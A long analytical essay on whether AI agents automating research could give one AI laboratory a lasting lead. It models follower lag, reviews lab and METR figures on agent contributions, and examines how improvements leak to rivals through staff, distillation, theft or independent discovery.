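| 2 | 10 units | 5 months |
| 5 | 40 units | 8 months |
| 10 | 90 units | 9 months |
| 100 | 990 units | 9.9 months |

If a leader becomes fifty times faster, its lead in ideas becomes 99 times as large, but its lead in time less than doubles. If the follower's research speeds up by the same factor, the gap in ideas grows by that factor and the lag does not change. The lag is shorter if the leader keeps accelerating than if its speed is constant. With the same *δ*, a leader whose speed doubles every seven months would be about seven months ahead of a follower that did no research of its own, compared with ten months at a constant speed. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, because each improvement in the leader's hoard represents less time as the pace rises.

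### What Gan assumed about the follower

The size of the ceiling depends on *δ*, which nobody has measured directly. Gan chose a value to fit the assumptions that a generic follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Both assumptions come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works. Gan treats them as inputs to a scenario and says they are not estimates of what any country can do.

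A follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that has stopped making progress, because copying slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. The follower must cover the last stretch mostly by its own research, and the more it relies on copying, the slower that stretch is. So the six-month lag and the one-year catch-up time together determine how much the follower relies on copying. In Gan's scenario the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start.

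This share is very sensitive to the assumed lag. In a simpler version of the calculation with constant speeds, Gan kept the 12-month catch-up time and varied the lag. Diffusion supplied 94% of the follower's progress if it was four months behind, 80% if it was six months behind, and 58% if it was eight. The fitted follower's own research is also very slow, at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability level, which is what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would achieve in the model. The leader could cut research from half of its computing power to about 0.9% and never fall behind, though its lead would shrink to almost nothing. A real competitor with large data centres and its own research staff may be quite different.

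Gan therefore also tried a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, is six months behind and copies nothing. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so the follower has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

Growth in computing power also shortens the time a follower needs to close a fixed capability gap. If both countries stop improving their systems but keep adding chips, the gap stays the same. But the time Gan's original follower would need to close it by secretly resuming research falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader could therefore have less and less time to react while benchmark scores stayed the same.

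If followers get most of their progress from the leader, slowing the leader slows them too. The AI Futures Project uses this to argue for domestic regulation. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to train on and worse algorithms to steal. The argument is weaker if a follower relies mainly on its own research.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the leader pulls others forward as strongly as in Gan's scenario. The study used a regression to predict how well a developer's new model would do at a particular capability from the performance of its previous model and of the best rival. Developers improved more in the capabilities where they were behind. But once the regression accounted for the developer's own previous model, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. This looks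 more like diminishing returns, in which a weak developer still has easy improvements to make, than like learning from whoever is ahead.

The evidence is observational, and the study could not identify the mechanism. The regression also excludes gains that every developer made in the same quarter, which would include ideas that spread quickly to the whole field. That is a reason to be wary of the 81% figure, and it means diffusion remains possible. If the follower advances mostly by finding easy improvements itself, it would catch a halted leader sooner than Gan's original scenario implies.

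### When the lag itself grows

None of this means that a leader can never gain time. In one month the follower moves up by some amount, and it once took the leader a certain time to cover the same ground. If the leader needed less than a month, the follower is now further behind. In general,

change in the lag per month = 1 − (follower's speed now) / (leader's speed when it was at the same level).

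If a follower takes a month to make the progress that took the leader three weeks, it falls about a week further behind. Whether the lag grows depends on the follower's speed compared with the leader's speed when it was at the same level. A follower can be much slower than today's leader and still keep the lag constant, because the leader now has better agents and more chips than it had then.

One reason the follower might move more slowly than the leader did at the same level is that it has less computing power. Suppose the follower always has a quarter of the leader's chips, both stocks double every six months, and no ideas leak. Suppose also that research speed at a given level rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes. A follower six months behind then has half the chips the leader had at that level, so it moves at about 71% of the leader's speed at that time, and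 its lag at first grows by about nine days a month. The growth slows as the lag lengthens, because the leader had fewer chips when it was at the follower's current level. The lag stops growing at 12 months, because the leader had as many chips 12 months ago as the follower has now.

If chips stop growing, that limit disappears. Eth and Davidson had this situation in mind, where progress comes from software alone. The follower with a quarter of the chips then always moves at half the speed the leader had at the same level, and its lag grows by half a month every month. Progress that takes the leader two years takes the follower four. On this arithmetic, a fast takeoff driven by software would be much more dangerous for a follower with few chips than one driven by growing data centres, unless ideas leak.

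A follower could also have weaker agents than the leader had at the same stage, even if its models do equally well on general tests. It may have worse tools for running experiments, or lack the leader's record of failed ideas. If this meant its agents did 20% less research at every stage, and progress fell in proportion, its lag would grow by about six days a month.

The follower's lag could also shrink. Whitfill has argued against the idea that self-improvement guarantees a lasting lead, because a follower that can use the leader's newest model for its own research gains the leader's research ability and can build the next model without paying to develop the earlier generations. This depends largely on whether the leader releases that model and whether it can stop competitors from using it for research.

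Slower leaks would also lengthen the lag. In the constant-speed formula, halving *δ* from 10% to 5% a month doubles the lag, so a leader ten times as fast as the follower's own research would be 18 months ahead instead of nine. Halving diffusion has a smaller effect on how long a follower takes to catch a leader that has stopped. In Gan's full model, that time rises only from 12 to 14.9 months, because the follower covers the final stretch mostly through its own research in either case.

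Gan's rule also assumes that more leaks out when there is more to leak. That is true when an intruder copies a laboratory's whole codebase, but an engineer who changes jobs can take only what one person remembers, however many discoveries the agents have made. Suppose that leaks bring the follower 30 ideas a month regardless of the gap, and that it finds 10 itself. If the leader has been finding 100 a month, the follower's lag grows by 0.6 months every month, without limit. If the leader finds 1,000 a month, the same leaks supply only 3% of what the follower needs to keep up.

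Kokotajlo made a similar claim in 2019, when he expected leaks to stay at roughly a human pace while research sped up. After withdrawing his argument, he still thought that slow leaks would help a leader and that a decisive lead was more likely than in past technological revolutions. But he could not tell whether the effect of slow leaks would outweigh the shrinking value of each private idea. Agents could speed up spying and copying as well as research, and then the ceiling might fall. Automation could also close one of the oldest routes by which ideas leave a company. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not quit to start a competitor.

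## How much of the laboratories' research do agents do so far?

The lead a laboratory could build with its agents depends on how much research they do and how much that speeds up the laboratory's work. Nearly all the figures on this come from the laboratories themselves, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures change from month to month, and each company chooses its own measures.

### The share of the work

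Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports, from internal data, that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. People wrote less than 20% of the code in May, because the figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and automatic code generators produced some of the rest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a later figure of more than 90% for November.

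Writing code is only one part of research, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure. It used a scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty tasks involved in research at a frontier company and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch called this a first attempt. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human in the loop.

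Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so a change in how staff write about their work could move the index even if the work stayed the same.

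On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks on people's instructions, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents' total running time overtook the staff's working time in about June, and by mid-August it came to 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November.

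OpenAI's agents still need human supervision. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to step in at least once.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six phases of research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents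 wrote. Deciding what to work on takes few words, so this fraction may understate the agents' part in planning, but OpenAI also reports that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Smaller developers use agents in a similar way. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the core contributors to an openly released model for mathematics and search rated their own workflow on a scale from 1 (basic assistance) to 5 (AI also chooses the research objectives). Their ratings ranged from 2 to 4 depending on the task, and they saw much more scope for agents in execution than in design.

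### What the agents improve

Google DeepMind gave an early and unusually concrete account of what an agent can improve when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models. A person supplies a working program and an automatic test. The models propose changes to the code, and the test scores each new version. The system stores the best versions and shows them to the models as starting points for the next round. It can try many changes this way before anyone looks at the results.

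Google used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Its data centres need a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, and a poor rule wastes capacity, for instance by leaving processors idle on a machine that has run out of memory. AlphaEvolve found a rule that recovered on average 0.7% of the data centres' computing resources. It also found a better way of dividing a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It sped up another kernel, used in the attention step of transformer models, by up to 32.5%, and simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. Google DeepMind reported that work on a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of engineers' time.

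Google used the scheduling rule for more than a year before announcing it, so the improvement was private during that time. It was also small. A laboratory would need about seventy gains of 1% to double its efficiency, even if each applied to the whole cost of training. The 23% and 1% figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Gemini helped make its own training cheaper, but Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months. Google also chose which successes to report.

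In a related test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

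The 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic points out, so it does not mean that the company can train its models 52 times as cheaply. Engineers at the large laboratories have already spent years tuning the code for their main training runs, so a success there may be closer to Google's 1%. The comparison between models is more informative, because results on the same task rose from below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it.

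Agents also do a lot of repair work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

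This pattern fits what researchers said at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that AI seemed most useful at the time for engineering tasks, especially coding. One participant from a frontier company had used internal tools to produce about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which models train), far more than he could have made himself.

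Anthropic agrees with Hanson that most progress in AI comes in small steps. It notes that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." Hanson expected small steps to keep developers close together, but Anthropic thinks Claude now does this kind of work well, which would let a single company automate much of it.

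### Choosing what to try

In each of these cases a person chose the problem, and there was usually a quick way to tell whether an attempt had worked. Research often lacks both a ready-made problem and a quick test. Anthropic tried to get closer to open-ended research in a project published in April 2026, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with each other, closed 97%. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

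The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A gain on a small test adds little to a laboratory's private build-up of improvements if it disappears at full scale.

Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models'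 suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The supervision project had a numerical score, so anyone could see whether an attempt had worked. An agent without a score has to judge for itself whether its result is sound and worth having. The project therefore fits Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that agents help most where results are easy to check, but it is a poor guide to research that has no score.

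The work that people still do then becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic found that human code review could not keep up once engineers started producing much more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. According to an October report from the company, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time while they wait for human input. Laboratories can remove some of this waiting by letting agents check each other's work, as Anthropic already does with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed code change. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service.

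### Why code and agent counts mislead

Laboratories' code output has risen much faster than anyone thinks their research has. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. When code takes little effort to produce, people also ask for code they would not have bothered to write before. Claude's 800 error fixes may have been four years of human work, but Anthropic offers them as an example of work that otherwise would not have happened, so they did not move the company's research forward by four years.

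Agent workdays have a similar problem. They measure how long agents run, so ten agents that try the same bad idea count for ten times as much as one. A single project can also dominate the total. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which comes to 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. They conclude that ratios of agents to people will soon be a poor measure of how much research agents have taken over, if they aren't already. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August has the same weakness.

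An index of how much work agents lead is more useful, but it does not measure speed. Suppose that Anthropic's index gave shares of working time, that the 26% of work led by Claude now took no time, and that Claude collaborated on another 64%. If collaboration halved the time for that 64% and the remaining 10% took as long as before, the work as a whole would take 42% of the old time, making it 2.4 times as fast. If collaboration saved only a tenth of the time, the work would be 1.5 times as fast. Both results fit the same index reading, and neither calculation includes the time experiments take to run.

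OpenAI's figures on experiments are a closer measure of progress, though they too are hard to interpret. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of agents rose over the same period, but so did the company's stock of chips, and either could explain the increase.

A change in OpenAI's security rules provides indirect evidence that chips are scarce. On 7 August the company restricted its most capable models, the Astra class, to more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips that teams used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2%, while use on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Teams evidently had other uses ready for the chips. A laboratory with a queue of experiments gains less from agents that propose new experiments than from agents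 that make experiments need fewer chips.

Staff surveys measure productivity directly, but people are poor judges of it. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

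### Is the laboratory faster?

The quantity that matters for a developer's lead is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Nobody has published a reliable figure for it. The nearest thing is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that the company's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's internal AI systems were likely contributing to the faster improvement.

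| What Anthropic's figures compare | Increase | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output in March 2026, with AI against without | about 4 times | Anthropic |
| Rate at which models improve on well-specified tasks, October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | METR, as Pistillo and colleagues report it |

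The increase is smaller for measures closer to progress in the models themselves. The rows cover different periods and start from different baselines, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the extra activity does not become progress. Even the last row does not isolate how much agents sped up progress, because Anthropic also had more staff and chips in 2026, so its models would probably have improved faster than before even without agents. The finding also covers well-specified tasks, where agents are likely to help most.

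METR's assessment is also hard for others to check. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing the company uses for safety was dropped partway through.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. In November it said in the registration document for its share offering that it might soon meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, implying that it had not yet done so. A one-off doubling would be less than the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues looked for.

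### What outsiders cannot see

People outside the laboratories would need better data to settle how much of the research agents do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics and suggests who should collect each one. Companies could track how their researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing between uses, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of labour. They could also run randomised trials that compare people and AI on the same work, though these would take much more effort than a survey. Governments could receive the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Independent groups could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

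Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. Headcount might fall because agents do the work or because the company is short of money. But if headcount stayed flat while spending on computing rose and researchers moved from writing code to choosing projects, that would be stronger evidence of automation than any one of these changes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measures of the agents' independence, such as how much computing they can use for experiments without asking anyone, and how many lines of research are led by agents at every step. These would show more directly whether a laboratory's agents could build up improvements without waiting for staff.

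Laboratories mostly do not report how much of their research agents do. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), which RAND published in October, found no systematic reporting of how much research AI has automated, how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. It also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. The missing figure on ideas matters most for judging whether a developer has a private lead. Google's account of AlphaEvolve shows that agents can find improvements that a company then uses in secret, but no company has published how many such improvements it holds, how large they are or how many attempts failed.

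The CSET workshop report is more pessimistic. Toner and colleagues write that outside knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. They also warn that better data might not settle the argument, because people who disagree about the future start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI writes a high share of the code but progress is modest, someone who expects bottlenecks can take this as proof that they are real, while someone who expects an explosion can take it as the early stage, before agents have taken over the last few tasks. The report concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that one could happen inside a company with few visible signs.

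Outside evaluators may see more in future. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'.

So far, there is fairly good evidence that agents find many small improvements. Some of it comes from systems in daily use, such as Google's scheduler, and agents' results on fixed tasks have improved quickly. The evidence that this makes a whole laboratory faster is weaker. It comes mostly from one company and is consistent with less than a twofold speed-up. It also does not show that this company is gaining on its competitors. OpenAI's agents took over a growing amount of work in the same months as Anthropic's, and if both laboratories sped up equally, the speed-up would not have helped either one find ideas faster than the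 other.

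## How would rivals get the same improvements?

A follower that lacks one of the leader's improvements can copy it or discover it independently. Automated research could speed up or slow down either route, but most of the evidence on both comes from industries where people did all the research.

### How fast companies' secrets used to leak

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly technological information reaches a firm's competitors. On average, competitors learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

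Rivals learned about new products faster than about new processes, which are changes in how a company makes what it sells. *Knowledge Spillovers of Products and Processes* (Davison, 2022) reports Mansfield's median times for rivals to learn of an innovation as 6 to 12 months for products and 12 to 18 months for processes. Competitors can buy a product and take it apart, but they seldom see inside the factory. Most of the things research agents improve, such as kernels, data filters and training code, are part of the production process, so the longer figure is the closer baseline for AI.

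Davison's own data point the same way. He sorted about a million patents of American manufacturing firms into products and processes, and found that later patents cited product patents about 19% more often than process patents, with a larger difference in fast-moving areas of technology. Citations are a rough measure of learning, because many inventors cite patents they hadn't heard of when they did the work. His data also leave out processes that firms kept secret, so the true difference may be larger.

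Firms rely on secrecy to protect their processes. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994 and asked managers what share of their recent innovations each kind of protection had worked for. Patents came last in most industries, while secrecy and being first mattered most. Secrecy was commonly the main protection for processes, including in semiconductors. They counted innovations without weighing their value, and note that a tenth of a firm's innovations might carry 90% of the value. Rivals could similarly get most of an AI laboratory's improvements but not the few most valuable ones.

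Published knowledge spreads faster than unpublished know-how. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to estimate that scientific results took 3.3 years to spread between firms, while technology at the same companies took 4.8 years. A laboratory that stops publishing therefore slows the spread of its ideas even if it does nothing else to protect them. The estimated delays are longer than Mansfield's because a citation appears only after someone has used the knowledge and written up the result.

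In the economy Mansfield studied, firms that leaked information and the rivals that learned it worked at roughly the same pace. If agents made a leader's research ten times faster and leaks still took a year, the leader would make what used to be ten years of progress before a follower learned of a given method. But leaks may not keep taking a year, because agents affect each way of copying differently.

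### What agents do to each way of copying

Human researchers publish partly to build their reputations, and agents have no careers to advance. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely out of public view. But a follower's agents could make much better use of whatever the leader did publish. They could read a paper, write any missing code and test the method on the follower's own models, without waiting for a researcher to have time.

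Know-how also spreads when engineers at competing firms help each other, which they often do. Von Hippel (1988) explains why in *The Sources of Innovation*. Much of what an engineer needs to know is too specialised to have been published. The engineer can work it out, which may be slow and expensive, or ask another specialist, and the best-informed specialists often work for competitors that make similar products. In at least one industry, those specialists were almost always willing to answer.

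An agent that lacks some know-how can ask another agent in the same laboratory or run the experiment itself, so fewer questions go to people outside. Agents also don't change employers, and as they take over the detailed work, each human employee will probably know a smaller share of it. But a hint from a former employee may become more valuable. If a rival's new hire mentions that the leader gained a lot from filtering its training data differently, a human team might never find time to follow this up, whereas a thousand agents could start trying filters that afternoon.

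Laboratories also buy chips, computing capacity and training data from some of the same suppliers, and a supplier can build what it learns from one customer into what it sells to the others. Google, itself a laboratory, rents its chips to other developers, including Anthropic, so part of AlphaEvolve's gain in chip design may reach a competitor without any leak. Agents generally let a laboratory do more of its own tuning and tell its suppliers less, but suppliers can run agents too, and a chipmaker has a strong incentive to sell its improvements to all its customers.

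Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and adapt it. Competitors can then study the model's architecture, but they cannot see how the developer filtered the data or which experiments failed. A leader that wants to keep its methods private is unlikely to release its best weights. Its rivals might still release theirs, which would help them keep up with each other, but the leader could use those models too.

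To use distillation, a follower needs only to be able to question the leader's model. It asks a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Agents could speed this up by writing the questions, checking the answers and finding where the new model is still weak. Distillation copies what a model can do, but not how its developer trained it. The follower may therefore get much of the benefit of improvements that made the leader's model more capable, but it still has to train at its own, higher cost if the leader found ways to make training cheaper.

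Rivals could gain much more through theft. In a laboratory staffed by people, knowledge is spread among hundreds of them, and a spy gets only part of it. AI agents leave their code, results and notes in files, and the best agent is itself a file of weights. An intruder who copied all these files would have both the research and the agents that did it. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after spying on the Manhattan Project, but a rival that already had enough suitable chips could use stolen code and weights almost at once.

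Security can make theft harder, but it can also hinder the leader's research. For example, OpenAI's teams moved chips away from its most capable models after the company restricted those models to more secure environments. Agents might help detect intruders, but they might also help intruders get in, and it is hard to know which side would gain more.

Automation probably makes it harder for rivals to get the improvements through people and easier to get them through files and public models. The leader has some control over the public models because it decides what to sell.

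### Borrowing the leader's researcher

Whitfill gave an example of how a follower could do its research with the leader's newest model. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a competitor could use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and might take the lead. Whitfill doubted that OpenAI could prevent this by blocking competitors from using GPT-8 this way, and asked whether anyone had shown how to do so legally or technically.

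Access to the leader's model gives the follower equally good agents, but not the improvements that went into making them. In the earlier example, the leader has 300 private gains of 1% and the follower has 200. If the follower had the same chips and rented the leader's best agents, the two could do similar amounts of research. The leader's better agents would no longer widen the gap, but the follower would still have to find the gains it lacked, while paying its competitor for the agents doing the search. It would get those gains more directly only if GPT-8 had learned OpenAI's methods from internal code and its output revealed them.

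Whitfill's readers pointed out several ways a leader could respond. It could keep its best general model for its own work and sell a much weaker one, sell a model that is very capable in a narrow field, or sell things its AI has made instead of the AI itself. If running a useful number of research agents takes a lot of computing power, it could also limit how much each customer may use. One reader thought someone would probably steal the weights anyway.

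OpenAI already hides the full reasoning traces (the step-by-step working) that its reasoning models write before answering, so that competitors cannot train on them. It has claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used outputs from OpenAI's models in training.

A developer usually has a new model to itself for a while, even if it does not mean to hoard it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Anthropic's staff were working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company described the model publicly in April. These periods let a developer use its newest agents in research before its competitors can rent them.

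A rival could rent the leader's public model, but the benefit would depend on how much better the leader's private model is than the public one. The rival would progress more slowly than the leader, though probably faster than it could with its own agents.

### Who expects laboratories to keep such models in-house

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

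Field and colleagues also looked at whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers. Some of them thought it would depend on the company, since Meta, for example, had been more open with its models than OpenAI.

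The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing the model would speed up competitors. In ten interviews, people mentioned the shortage of chips. Chips that serve customers cannot run research agents at the same time, and one researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. On that reasoning, a laboratory might hold back its best model to use the chips for research, even if it had no interest in secrecy. In six interviews, people raised the danger that others would copy or misuse a released model.

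Money was also the main reason interviewees gave for expecting a release, and it came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that researchers overrate the chance of secrecy, since companies have to raise many billions of dollars a year and show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, people mentioned that governments might intervene. In four, they argued that laboratories know little about most industries and could earn more by selling AI to customers who do. Three researchers doubted that secrecy would work at all, because staff change employers, spies steal information and competitors make the same discoveries.

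The two sides are easier to reconcile than the counts suggest. One doctoral student expected each company to train a large model, keep it private and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Competitors could not distil the large model itself, and the company's own agents could still use it.

The study is better evidence of which reasons people find persuasive than of what companies will do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. Ten came through professional contacts or recommendations, and others had already published on self-improving AI. One author devised the categories, and an AI system sorted the answers into the positions counted above. The interviews are also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

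### Do small improvements leak less than big ones?

A large idea is hard to hide because it usually shows in a product and people talk about it. A 1% gain might be a changed line in a data filter or a kernel, which customers can't see and few employees know about. If AI agents found it, there may be no employee who remembers it. It may also be too small for a competitor's engineers to spend a week copying.

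Small improvements may also depend on one another. A training schedule that works with one architecture and one mix of data may not help with another. Suppose ten improvements work only as a set, and each has an independent 50% chance of reaching the follower. The follower would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten. If each improvement worked on its own, the follower could expect to use five.

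This protects the leader when improvements leak one at a time. It does not help much against an intruder who copies the whole codebase, because the intruder gets all ten parts at once. A few members of the team that built the system could also take most of the parts with them if they left together.

Agents make small improvements cheaper to reproduce, which works against the leader. Much of the cost of research goes into attempts that fail. METR estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun that each 1% gain took about $2,500 of human labour. If 19 attempts in 20 fail and all cost the same, a competitor that knew exactly which idea worked could test it for about $125. A vaguer hint saves less, but agents can test many versions of a vague idea. They can also pursue improvements that would not justify an engineer's time.

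Rivals can pick up hints from outside a developer's laboratory. If the developer starts selling the same quality of answer at half the price, its rivals know that some saving exists. Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities, and a rival can learn from either which line of research is worth continuing.

A competitor may also not need the same improvements. Hyperdimensional reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each laboratory's efficiency rises about fourfold a year, and adds that these gains come from many different sources. If one laboratory saves 20% through its data and another saves 20% through its kernels, the two are level without having learned anything from each other.

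I expect small improvements to leak more slowly than large ones as long as the agents' files stay secure, because outsiders are less likely to notice each one and have less reason to look for it. A single theft of those files could undo this advantage.

### Finding the same things independently

A leader can also lose its exclusive hold on an improvement when nothing leaks. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", made by several people without access to one another's work. On this view, a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. One of his examples, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

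Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought that discoveries become almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the same problem. The leading AI laboratories nearly meet these conditions. They have read the same papers, use similar chips and architectures, and all want cheaper training.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as equivalent discoveries if they independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new papers instead of the old one. Breakthroughs tended to have more than one discoverer, and a few had many. Two papers that displace the same predecessor may contain different ideas, but that matters little here, because a rival can catch up with a different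 improvement that does the same job.

Rivals may be less likely to discover a 1% gain independently than a breakthrough. The New Things Under the Sun review *How common is independent discovery?* concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for the rest. Many people work on a famous problem, but perhaps nobody else is working on a particular data filter. AI agents could change this, because a laboratory with a hundred thousand of them can search for small improvements too.

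Large ideas can spread quickly in AI, as reasoning models did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, but hid the model's full reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it reported to be comparable to OpenAI's. DeepSeek also released the weights and described how it had trained the model, so other developers no longer had to rediscover the method. In such a case, the leader's method stops being secret once one competitor finds it and publishes it.

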